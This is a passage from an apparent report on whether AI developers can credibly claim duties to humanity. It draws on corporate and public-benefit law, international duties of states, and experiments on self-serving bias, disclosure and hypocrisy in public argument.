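An AI developer could say that it is like the medical board, because it understands its own systems better than any outsider does. This is a good reason to listen to the developer, but not necessarily to let it decide. Courts get much of their expertise from witnesses paid by the parties, but leave the verdict to a judge or jury. The developer could reply that some knowledge is hard to pass on. Vermeule reports this argument as a defence of letting legislators draw their own electoral districts, which they know from long experience. How much an outside examiner with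 full access would miss is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between testing a model and drawing a district.

### Companies and their shareholders

Company law first applied the strict trust rule but later abandoned it. Directors can now do business with their own company if the terms are fair, and the terms are presumed fair if colleagues with no stake in the deal approve them. Dodge v Ford Motor Company (1919) is the most famous American case on a separate question, whether directors can favour people other than shareholders.

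Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company. In 1916 he stopped paying special dividends to build a huge new plant, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% and were starting to make cars of their own, sued. Ford testified that the company had made too much money already and that he wanted to spread the benefits of its success. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion, because judges "are not business experts". Ford lost partly because he was candid. If he had said that cheap cars would bring in more money in the long run, which was probably true, the court would have had much less reason to interfere.

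A Delaware judge ruled similarly in eBay v Newmark (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified advertising website craigslist and ran it largely as a community service, with most listings free. They feared that eBay, which owned 28%, would take over and change that, so they adopted a plan that would dilute the stake of any shareholder who bought too many more shares. The judge cancelled the plan, holding that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot defend a policy by saying that it deliberately forgoes profit for the good of others. He did not order craigslist to charge for its listings.

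*Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, gives the general rule that directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people only so far as this advances stockholders' financial interests. In this report's terms, their weight on others must be 0. They can still treat outsiders well as a means to profit, and courts rarely question directors who say this is their reason.

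### What Delaware's public benefit statute requires

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has offered the public benefit corporation as an alternative since 2013. Under section 365(a), as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 365 (Duties of directors)* (2026), directors must balance stockholders' returns against the stated benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Giving the benefit or those people's interests a weight of 0 is therefore unlawful, at least on paper, though the statute doesn't specify what weight they should get. This counts against the role reading of the strict claim.

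Outsiders cannot sue over the balance. Under Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Section 367 limits any action over the balance to shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* also explains. A plaintiff would therefore need a $10 billion stake in a private company worth $500 billion, but only a $2 million stake if the company were listed. Even shareholders who can sue might see their shares fall in value if they won.

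Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could also take a company like OpenAI to court. The attorney general's power to sue is well established for charities, including the foundation that controls OpenAI. Whether that power extends to enforcing the balancing requirement is less clear, because section 367 makes no obvious exception for public officials.

If a suitable shareholder does sue, the court applies a fairly lenient test to the directors' decision. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* reports that on July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on the duties of directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation. When directors sell control of a conventional company, the 1986 Revlon case requires them to get the best price reasonably available for stockholders.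 The court held that this duty is inconsistent with the duty to balance. It then applied a safe harbour in section 365(b), which protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* reports that the court also raised the possibility of a stricter test and suggested that the process in this case would have passed it.

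Suppose one bidder offers $100 a share, while another offers $92 and would continue the company's public work. A conventional board that has decided to sell for cash normally has to take the $100. The board of a public benefit corporation can take the $92 if its directors are well informed and have no personal stake in the choice. It can probably also take the $100. The law therefore protects directors who give weight to other people's interests but does little to compel those who don't.

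Directors who fail to balance competing interests also face little financial risk. Under section 365(c), if a director had no conflict of interest, such a failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate of incorporation says it does. Companies can therefore usually shield the director from damages.

Shareholders also get information that the public may not. A public benefit corporation must report on its progress to its stockholders at least every two years, but it has to publish the report or use an outside standard only if its certificate or bylaws require it. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025) objects that AI companies choose purposes too vague to test. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, declared that its purpose was to "understand the universe". Marquis would require companies to adopt measurable goals with deadlines and publish independent audits.

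Many American states have older laws that let the directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and local communities when they sell the company. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under such laws in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but did very little to protect anyone else. This supports the incentives reading, since the law allowed them to do more. Public benefit corporations might do better, because their directors are required, not just permitted, to balance shareholders' interests with those of others, and many of their founders wanted that duty.

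### Whether a company can have two objectives

The economist Michael Jensen thought nobody could follow an instruction like Delaware's. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), he argued that it is logically impossible to maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. Suppose the owners tell a manager to maximise both profit and market share. Up to a point, she can increase both by cutting prices. Beyond that point, she can gain market share only by giving up profit, and she can't tell from her instructions when to stop. Jensen concluded that a company needs a single objective, and he recommended its long-run market value.

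He claimed that society does best when companies maximise their value, though he did not think that investors matter more than other people. He made exceptions for monopolies and for harms that markets don't price, such as pollution, and left those to governments. Like the lawyer's, this division of labour depends on somebody else doing the rest of the work.

Jensen is right that managers can't follow an instruction to "maximise both", but they can maximise a weighted sum of the two aims, which is a single objective. Suppose a company would earn $100 million if it did no safety testing, and that spending *s* million dollars on testing is worth 20√*s* million to outsiders. If the company gives outsiders' benefit a weight of *w* relative to its own profit, it maximises 100 − *s* + 20*w*√*s*, and so spends 100*w*² million dollars on testing. That is nothing at *w* = 0, $25 million at *w* = 0.5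 and the whole $100 million at *w* = 1. Jensen understood that managers could work with an explicit trade-off, and he complained that people who wanted companies to serve everyone wouldn't specify one.

His more practical worry remains, because outsiders still can't tell from a single choice how much weight a company gives their interests. A company with no concern for them would also spend $25 million on testing if it expected spending $*s* million to bring in $10√*s* million in extra profit, and it would stop testing as soon as its customers lost interest.

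A manager who never has to state how much weight she gives each group's interests can also keep changing it. She can close one factory and cite the shareholders' interests, then keep another open in her home town and cite the workers'. If she answers to everyone, she can justify almost any decision. Greg Curtis, of Patagonia's nonprofit shareholder, likewise complained to Latsonas that boards can invoke competing aims to protect their decisions from scrutiny.

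An outsider who compares several decisions can sometimes catch such changes. If a company pays $1 million to spare outsiders a harm of $1.5 million, it must give their harm at least two-thirds the weight of its own costs. If it then refuses to pay $1 million to spare them a harm of $5 million, that weight must be below a fifth. The company has either changed its policy or made different estimates, and an auditor could ask which it was.

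This would be easier if companies stated in advance how they weigh competing interests, as some governments do in effect. The US Department of Transportation, for example, publishes the dollar value it assigns to preventing one death, about $13 million in 2023. Critics can dispute the number and check whether officials used it. Delaware does not require public benefit corporations to publish anything similar.

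But Jensen's own standard is looser than it looks, because long-run value depends on forecasts. A manager can defend many pet projects by predicting that they will eventually pay off. Investors who doubt her can sell their shares, and the falling price gives outsiders a rough measure of that doubt, but benefit to humanity has no market price that could provide a similar check.

### States and humanity

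Governments have the same difficulty, because they represent their own citizens but a dam or a coal plant can affect people far beyond the border. The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that states have obligations to those people even without a treaty. He compared a modern state to a family in a small flat in a crowded tower block, where what one household does affects the others.

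The duties Benvenisti had in mind are modest. A government should take foreigners' interests into account, give them a chance to be heard and explain its decisions to them. It should also give way when this would place little or no burden on its own citizens. When the two groups' interests seriously conflict, it can still prefer its citizens. Benvenisti therefore asks governments to give foreigners' interests some weight, but it could be very small.

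Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent go further in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that a state is a fiduciary for everyone under its power, foreigners included, because those people cannot easily escape it. They also argue that states hold their authority jointly on behalf of humanity, and they use this to explain why the bans on slavery and torture bind every state, whether or not it has agreed to them.

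Criddle's *Liberty in Loyalty* defends trust law's ban on unauthorised conflicts of interest and of duty, on the grounds that people must not be at the mercy of a fiduciary's power. The ban covers only unauthorised conflicts, so Criddle can also hold that every government has duties both to its citizens and to humanity, provided both duties belong to the office from the start. Such a government is like the trustee who has to be fair to the widow and her stepchildren. The weak point in this comparison is that somebody set up the widow's trust and chose whom it would serve, whereas humanity never set up any government, and most citizens would not think they had authorised theirs to serve foreigners.

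The usual objection is that no one can enforce such duties. Foreigners have no vote, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. When fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms in Washington State, arbitrators made Canada pay and ordered limits on the fumes. But the American government backed the farmers, and Canada had agreed to the arbitration. Farmers from a weak country would have had much worse prospects.

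States can sometimes go to court to enforce duties to humanity. In 2022 the International Court of Justice allowed The Gambia to pursue a case against Myanmar for alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no harm. Both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, and the court held that every party to it has an interest in the others' compliance. But the court cannot force states to obey its rulings, and few duties to humanity are backed by a treaty like this one.

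A duty that no court enforces can still be a duty, so the objection weakens credibility more than it weakens the claim that governments ought to consider foreigners. It also weakens Benvenisti's duties less than more ambitious ones, because compliance with them is easier to check. A farmer downstream of a foreign dam may never learn how much weight the government gave to her fields, but she can find out whether it held a hearing and answered her objections, although it could do both and still carry out its original plan.

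## How far interests bend judgement and decisions

A government could also hold that hearing in good faith and still find its own engineers more convincing than the farmer. The judgement reading of the strict claim concerns this kind of failure. Psychologists and economists have tested it in many experiments, mostly by giving people the same facts but assigning them to different sides.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes two early examples. In the first, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each university's students counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students counted against it. In the second, experimenters told people that somebody had earned $25 for seven hours' work, and asked what someone who had worked ten hours should get.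 People asked for $35.24 on average when they were the one who had worked ten hours, but thought $30.29 was fair when they were the one who had worked seven.

The pay experiment roughly shows how large the bias is. At the same hourly rate, ten hours would earn $35.71, almost exactly what people asked for themselves. They agreed that another person should also get more for working longer, but allowed that person a premium of only $5.29, compared with $10.24 for themselves. So they valued someone else's extra hours about half as much as their own.

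### Reading a case from one side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested when this bias arises. Autor describes their design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Pairs of students read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 of real money, and they lost some of that money to legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to agree, a judge's award of $30,560 applied. The judge had chosen it after reading the same pages, and the students didn't know the amount while they bargained.

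Before bargaining, the students guessed the judge's award and wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement. They earned a $1 bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the actual award, which gave them a small incentive to guess honestly.

Some of the same researchers had run a version of this experiment in 1993. McAdams (1998) reports in an encyclopedia entry that the plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', a gap of almost half the real award. Their ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 apart. Pairs with wider gaps settled less often, but this could be because stubborn people both exaggerate their claims and refuse to compromise.

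The 1995 experiment dealt with that possibility by changing only the order of events. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and the others learned it after they had read it and made their guesses. McAdams reports that 72% of pairs settled when they knew their sides from the start, compared with 94% when they learned them later. The two sides disagreed about the award, and about what was fair, only if they had known their roles while reading.

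Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, but one had read the evidence as plaintiffs and defendants, while the other had read it before being assigned roles. This suggests that the bias arises while people are taking in information, and that someone who has already formed a neutral view doesn't easily abandon it on acquiring a stake. A lawyer could in principle use this by studying the file before learning who the client is, but a company that examines its own product can't, because it has a stake from the start.

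Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, gave most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication a success, because its results mostly point in the same direction as the original's. They also found that knowing roles in advance affected settlement only by changing how people weighed the legal arguments, as the original theory predicts. It seems best to treat the jump from 72% to 94% as an overestimate. The evidence that roles change what people believe is stronger, because it comes from many more experiments.

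### Professionals who mean to be neutral

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists may have more reason to take care than students playing at lawsuits for a few dollars. Under their professional codes, they must be objective whoever hires them, and they may have to defend their conclusions under cross-examination. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 of these experts to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. Each expert scored the offenders on two widely used measures of risk.

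Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The gap between the two groups' averages was up to 0.85 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate an offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The gap was wider on a psychopathy checklist, which leaves a lot to the scorer's judgement, than on a scale based largely on age and criminal record.

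This is a large effect for such a weak cause, since the experts had no long relationship with the client and their careers did not depend on the result. But the two sides' scores still overlap a great deal. The defence's expert would give the higher score in more than a quarter of those random pairings, so the experts were clearly still responding to the files.

Murrie does not think the participants were cynical. In Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013), he said that most people in the field "really do try to be objective". According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, he and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores to compare with the others', but the participants still did not think the bias applied to them. In the same article, Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, described his colleagues' attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

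The scores alone can't rule out that some experts knowingly slanted their opinions to please a client. Experimenters can test whether advocacy changes what people privately think by paying them to be accurate. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) ran ten experiments with 3,104 people. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone was enough to change their beliefs about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment. The bias persisted when people could earn money by forming accurate beliefs. It also appeared among practising lawyers, who are trained to think they can argue for a client without being persuaded themselves.

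Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, found much the same with people who had stopped playing a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. They still leaned towards their old side when predicting the court's ruling, even when offered a substantial payment for accuracy. Engel and Glockner also describe an earlier experiment by Dan Simon and others, in which participants learned that the judge had already decided. Their views could no longer help either party, but their own verdicts still favoured the side they had been playing.

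Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that law students were biased toward their assigned side within 40 minutes of receiving it. Reminding them to be neutral didn't help.

Taking a side may also change how people see their opponents. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) argue that competition itself triggers a distinctive way of thinking, which includes "myside bias", the tendency to see one's own case as stronger than it is. According to Temple Law School's summary of the work, negotiators come to see themselves as just and reasonable and the other side as neither. In *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on American legal procedure, Simon concludes that an adversarial role affects how people interpret evidence, what they believe and what they want to happen. If this is right, a person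 with a stake will underestimate a danger partly because she distrusts the people who warn her about it, and more warnings from them might do little good.

These experiments rightly assign sides at random to isolate the effect of a role, but outside the laboratory people choose their employers. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Lawyers can also keep looking until they find a helpful expert. The bias among experts in real trials could therefore easily be larger than Murrie and his colleagues measured. Most of an AI developer's staff have likewise chosen to build AI, and people who think nobody should build it rarely apply.

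### Whether warnings help

The standard remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. Disclosure is meant to make advisers behave better because others know what they stand to gain, or at least to lead listeners to discount the advice.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance. Each estimator received a suggested figure from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, but others earned more if it was high, and only some of the estimators they advised were told about that incentive.

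Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. For example, if a listener subtracts $2 because of a disclosed conflict but the adviser has meanwhile added $4, the disclosure leaves her estimate $2 further off.

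Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why the advice got worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments that support both explanations.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that disclosure helped in some studies, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might prevent its harmful effects. But they argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose surgeon sincerely believes in surgery gets no such clue. Reputation may not prevent these effects, since Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also report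 perverse effects of disclosure in an experiment where advisers had reputations to protect.

In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues cite, teaching bargainers about self-serving bias also failed to reduce it, and they settled just as often as before. They expected their opponents to show the bias but thought they were immune themselves.

A more demanding exercise worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, 98 business students bargained over the same motorcycle case, this time for points towards their grades. After reading the file, some of them had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The two sides' predictions of the award differed by an average of $21,783 among pairs who had not done this, and $4,676 among pairs who had. Nine of the 26 pairs who had not listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who had.

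Looking for counterarguments has also reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias in other experiments. It probably works because a partisan reader more often gives too little thought to inconvenient evidence than rejects it. A general reminder to be fair, like the one Spamann's students received, doesn't direct attention to any particular fact.

With only 49 pairs, the true benefit could be much smaller. The instructions also explained that people in disputes are often surprised by how badly they do, so some students may have made modest predictions because they thought the researchers wanted them. The students also had an incentive to be realistic, since an overoptimistic bargainer would soon be paying legal fees, but a manager who lists her own product's weaknesses may never learn whether she gave them enough weight.

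More information can also help, although McAdams reports that Babcock and her co-authors worried it would give each side more to misread. In *Blind Spots*, Konow (2004) varied people's stakes and information, and found that better information made them more impartial. He also found a well-behaved trade-off between self-interest and fairness, which implies that people's interests had not blinded them completely.

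### Commissioners, judges and central bankers

Some officials have to serve everyone but owe their jobs to one group. They are closer to this report's subject than students considering a motorcycle case, because their decisions are real and they have promised to be impartial.

The European Union's treaties require members of the European Commission, its executive, to act in the Union's general interest and independently of the governments that nominate them. In 2018 the economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider examined whether commissioners' nationalities affect how much EU money each country receives. They focused on the commissioner for agriculture, the only one with sole responsibility for a particular fund. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a country's share of the whole EU budget rises by one percentage point, or about €850 million a year, while one of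 its citizens holds that post.

Gehring and Schneider found no sign that countries' budget shares had been rising before they got the post of agriculture commissioner, as might be expected if countries got it because they already expected more farm money. The researchers could not observe the commissioners' motives. A commissioner may favour her own country because she thinks its farmers are the neediest, perhaps because she knows them best, or because she wants to return to a career in national politics.

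The effect is large for the country but small relative to the budget, since about 99% of the money goes where it would have gone anyway. That figure doesn't measure how impartial commissioners are, because rules, colleagues and other governments limit how much money a commissioner can redirect. Even one who cared only about her own country might not have been able to send it much more.

Judges at the International Court of Justice have much more freedom, since nobody can overrule a judge's own vote. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time, and they also favoured states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, also found that judges favoured their home states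 in the court's cases from 2005 to 2016.

To see how strong this bias might be, suppose a judge's home state deserves to win half its cases. A judge who voted for it whenever it deserved to win, and in 80% of the cases when it didn't, would side with it 90% of the time. That is fairly close to the strict claim. The true figure would be lower than 80% if states are careful to fight only the cases they should win, because an impartial judge would then also side with them more than half the time.

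The court's founders seem to have expected this. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint a judge for its case, so both parties usually have a judge who is likely to favour them. Those two votes tend to cancel out, leaving the fifteen or so other judges to decide the case. Like Madison's remedy, this uses rival interests to make up for the lack of better motives. It doesn't protect states that aren't parties to the case but will have to live with the precedent.

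The regional bank presidents of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, show a milder tilt towards their own districts. A committee of seven governors in Washington and five regional presidents sets interest rates for the whole country, and most regional presidents take turns voting. Bobrov, Kamdar and Ulate (2025) found in *Regional Dissent* that when a district's unemployment rate was one percentage point above the national rate, its president was about nine percentage points more likely to dissent in favour of lower interest rates.

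An earlier study, the Boston Fed's *Regional Economic Conditions and the FOMC Votes of District Presidents* (1991), tested whether local conditions had too much influence on the votes and found little sign that they did. The newer study had several more decades of votes to draw on.

Local knowledge might explain part of this. If jobs disappear in Ohio before they disappear elsewhere, a president from Cleveland might vote for lower rates out of concern for the whole country. But presidents also attend and speak at meetings when they can't vote, so if they were simply passing on useful news, their district's economy should have affected the interest rate in those years too. At the 472 meetings between 1969 and 2019, it did so only when the president had a vote.

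Even so, a president from a struggling district votes with the majority most of the time. A difference of nine percentage points is detectable over decades, but in any single meeting the national economy predicts a president's vote far better than the regional economy does.

### How large the tilt is

The strict claim requires that a party give no weight to others' interests, and almost none of these results fit it. People who had worked seven hours still offered more to a stranger who had worked ten. Murrie's experts mostly agreed about which offenders were dangerous, and regional presidents usually vote for the same interest rate as the governors. The judges in The Hague come closest to fitting the claim, but even they vote against their own governments about one time in ten.

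A moderate bias can still decide the outcome when the choice is close. In the earlier three-option example, a decision-maker who gave outsiders a weight of 0.3 would choose the harmful option A only if she underestimated the harm by more than two-thirds. Babcock and colleagues report that plaintiffs in their experiments predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, so we might suppose that a stake can make a harm look half its real size. That probably overstates the effect, because neutral readers' predictions would presumably fall between those of plaintiffs and defendants.

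If she counted a harm of 30 as 15, she would still choose option B. But if the true harm were 15 and she counted it as 7.5, A's score would rise from 5.5 to 7.75, just above B's 7.2, and she would choose A, sincerely believing she had been fair to everyone. Biases of the size found in laboratories should therefore produce many wrong decisions when the options are close and few when one is clearly better.

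This is reassuring only if flagrant cases are easy to recognise. The forensic experts differed most on the measure that left most to their judgement, and students who disagreed about a road accident at least had sworn testimony to read. People estimating a danger that has never occurred have less evidence to constrain them. Nobody has measured how far a stake in the answer could shift their estimates, but it could well be by more than a factor of two.

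Good faith doesn't prevent bias. Many of the people in these studies were biased even though they were trying to be accurate, often with money or professional pride at stake. Sincerity still helps, because a sincere person who is asked for the weaknesses of her own case will list important ones, while a cynic will list ones that don't matter. But learning that a decision-maker is sincere should only slightly increase an outsider's confidence that the decision is right.

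The field studies are weaker evidence about sincerity, because they can't separate biased beliefs from a wish to please. A judge in The Hague may sincerely find his government's lawyers more persuasive, or he may want its support for another term. These explanations call for different remedies. Longer terms without reappointment would help if judges are trying to please their governments, but would leave a sincere bias in place for longer.

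### From people to firms

Nearly all of this research is about individuals, whereas a firm's decisions come from many people, some of whom disagree. The firm itself doesn't have a mind that could be biased, and it can organise these people in ways that an individual can't organise her own thoughts.

Some evidence comes from people who bargain for organisations. Babcock and Loewenstein wrote to every school board president and every head of a teachers' union in Pennsylvania, as Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes. They asked each to list nearby districts comparable to their own, because negotiators use such lists to argue about pay. The unions picked districts with higher salaries than the boards did, by about $700, or 2.4% of a typical teacher's salary. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) uses this study to argue that the bias found in their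 experiments also affects real negotiations. Strikes were more likely where the union's and board's lists differed more. Autor notes in his lecture that some answers may have been strategic, and that people were not randomly assigned to run unions or school boards.

A group can correct its members' mistakes when those mistakes are independent, but not when everyone shares the same bias. Suppose nine directors should delay a product if it would do more than 10 units of harm, and the true figure is 12. If each director's estimate is right on average but typically off by 4, each has a 69% chance of seeing that the product should wait, and a majority has an 89% chance. If a common stake lowers everyone's estimate by 4, those chances fall to 31% and about 11%. The board is then more likely to be wrong than a single director, and it may also be more confident because its members agree.

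Firms have some advantages, however. They can give the same file to two teams and tell only one of them what the company hopes to find. They can pay their safety staff a salary that doesn't depend on sales. And while most people in a lawsuit never have another, a firm makes similar decisions repeatedly, so it can record its forecasts and find out which way they tend to err.

Whether firms use these advantages depends on their incentives, and the evidence on company directors is discouraging. Bebchuk and colleagues examined about a hundred company sales. Private equity firms often cut costs after a purchase, so employees had good reason to worry, but directors obtained few protections for outsiders, and most of those were cosmetic. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that directors have reasons not to protect outsiders beyond the point where it helps shareholders.

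This looks more like a weight of 0 than anything the psychologists found, but we can't tell from the deals exactly what weight the directors used. Suppose a buyer would have guaranteed the workers severance pay worth $8 million in return for $5 million off the price. A board that turned this down must have given the workers' interests a weight below about 0.6, which could still be well above 0. We could infer a weight close to 0 only if the board refused protections that were cheap and very valuable to the workers. But it would be surprising if such bargains were hardly ever available across a hundred deals.

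A sale is also an unusual situation. Many of the directors were about to leave and would never again need the goodwill of the workers or the town. Like Vermeule's tennis players near the end of a match, they no longer had to fear retaliation. A board that expects to deal with the same people for another ten years has more reason to treat them well, even if it cares about them no more than these directors did.

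The findings on individuals probably carry over best to the parts of a firm's decision that depend on judgement, such as how dangerous a product is or whether a critic is worth listening to. They carry over less well to what the firm does with those judgements. An engineer who has honestly concluded that a product is unsafe can still lose the argument to a colleague with a sales target. A firm can reduce biased judgement by having a team write the strongest case against its own plans, much as Babcock's students listed the weaknesses in their own side's case. The executives who read the team's arguments will still know which side they are on, so this should help more if someone without a stake reads them too.

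## What a public declaration can convey

Most outsiders never see the arguments that a company's executives read. They have to rely on what the company says in public, such as OpenAI's 2018 statement that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Many people suspect that anyone who makes such a claim is hiding a narrower interest.

Marx and Engels, in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript from 1845–46, argued that any class that wants to rule has to present its own interest as everyone's interest. It can do this without lying, because they thought the claim is partly true at first. A rising class shares many interests with the other groups that the old rulers held down, and its separate interest develops after it has won. If they were right, checking whether a declaration is sincere will not show how the speaker will behave later. Altman's 2017 remark about shareholders, for example, could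 easily have been sincere, since OpenAI had none at the time.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, adapting a line from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, wrote more bluntly that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He was thinking of states that go to war in humanity's name, which he thought take over a word that should cover everyone and deny it to the enemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes that he actively supported National Socialism. That doesn't refute him, but people who attack talk of humanity can have particular interests too.

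These two suspicions have different implications for a listener. Suppose she thinks that 30% of developers would accept real losses for the public's sake. If all of those developers declare that they serve humanity, and 90% of the others do too, a declaration should raise her estimate only from 30% to 32%. This roughly follows from Marx and Engels's view that everyone seeking power talks this way. Schmitt's maxim requires the declaration to lower her estimate, which happens only if public-spirited developers make such declarations less often than the rest. If only half of the public-spirited developers did so, her estimate would fall to 19%. Schmitt's point about enemies is a reason to fear such language in wartime, but it doesn't establish how often honest people use it.

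### Hypocrisy as a constraint

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thinks that public-spirited language can improve what people do even when they use it insincerely. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, a French translation of a 1995 essay, assumes that everyone in an assembly pursues their own advantage and asks why they still argue in terms of the public good. One reason is that members with nothing at stake may vote for whichever side has the better argument. Another is that people disapprove of open appeals to self-interest. A speaker who seems to stand on principle can also make his opponents give way, because they don't expect him to compromise.

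All of these reasons require that some people really care about impartiality, since otherwise there would be no point in imitating them. Elster suspects that a few such people may be enough to make many others act as if they cared, but he admits this is speculation.

Listeners distrust an impartial argument that suits the speaker too well, so a speaker can't attach a noble reason to whatever he wants. If rich people propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, few listeners will believe it is meant to help the poor. They would do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor. To be plausible, they give up part of what they wanted, and poorer people gain something. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

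In the earlier three-option example, a developer that cares nothing for outsiders wants option A. If people know how much A would harm outsiders, the developer can't defend A in impartial terms, but it can defend B, which benefits everyone. Like a fine, having to argue in public could therefore lead the developer to choose B without changing its motives.

Elster's own examples show how weak this constraint can be. In the 1920s, Yale officials wanted to admit fewer Jewish students but were unwilling to set an open quota because of a recent scandal at Harvard. They instead adopted a policy of geographical diversity, knowing that a large share of Jewish applicants came from around New York. The policy looked impartial because it might help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee, but it still did much of what the officials wanted. American politicians similarly used literacy tests to keep black and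 Catholic citizens from voting.

A hypocrite gives up little by invoking a respectable principle that happens to fit their interest closely. The argument that humanity will be safer if careful companies lead in AI fits a leading AI company's interests about as closely as geographical diversity fitted Yale's.

Publicity also has drawbacks. Elster compares the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of noisy spectators, with the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met in secret. In Paris, speakers tried to outdo one another in radicalism, and lists of those who had opposed radical measures circulated in the city. The Americans reasoned better and found it easier to change their minds. But secrecy also let them bargain more brutally. Southern delegates hardly tried to defend slavery as morally right and instead threatened to leave the union. Elster suggests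 they might have had to be less blunt in public.

Eriksen (2009) objects that Elster attributes even arguing mainly to self-interest, although Elster borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a better argument can persuade by its own force. If Eriksen is right, public debate may also change what some participants want.

A declaration can also gain force later, because other people can hold its author to it. OpenAI gave up nothing by publishing its Charter, but Delaware later made the Charter's principles one of its conditions for the company's reorganisation. A company that foresees this has a reason to word its next declaration more vaguely.

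### How much an interested party can say

Elster's listeners can often see for themselves that an argument is bad, but they are in a weaker position when the speaker knows facts they don't, as a developer does about its own system. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a speaker can convey through cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and bind no one.

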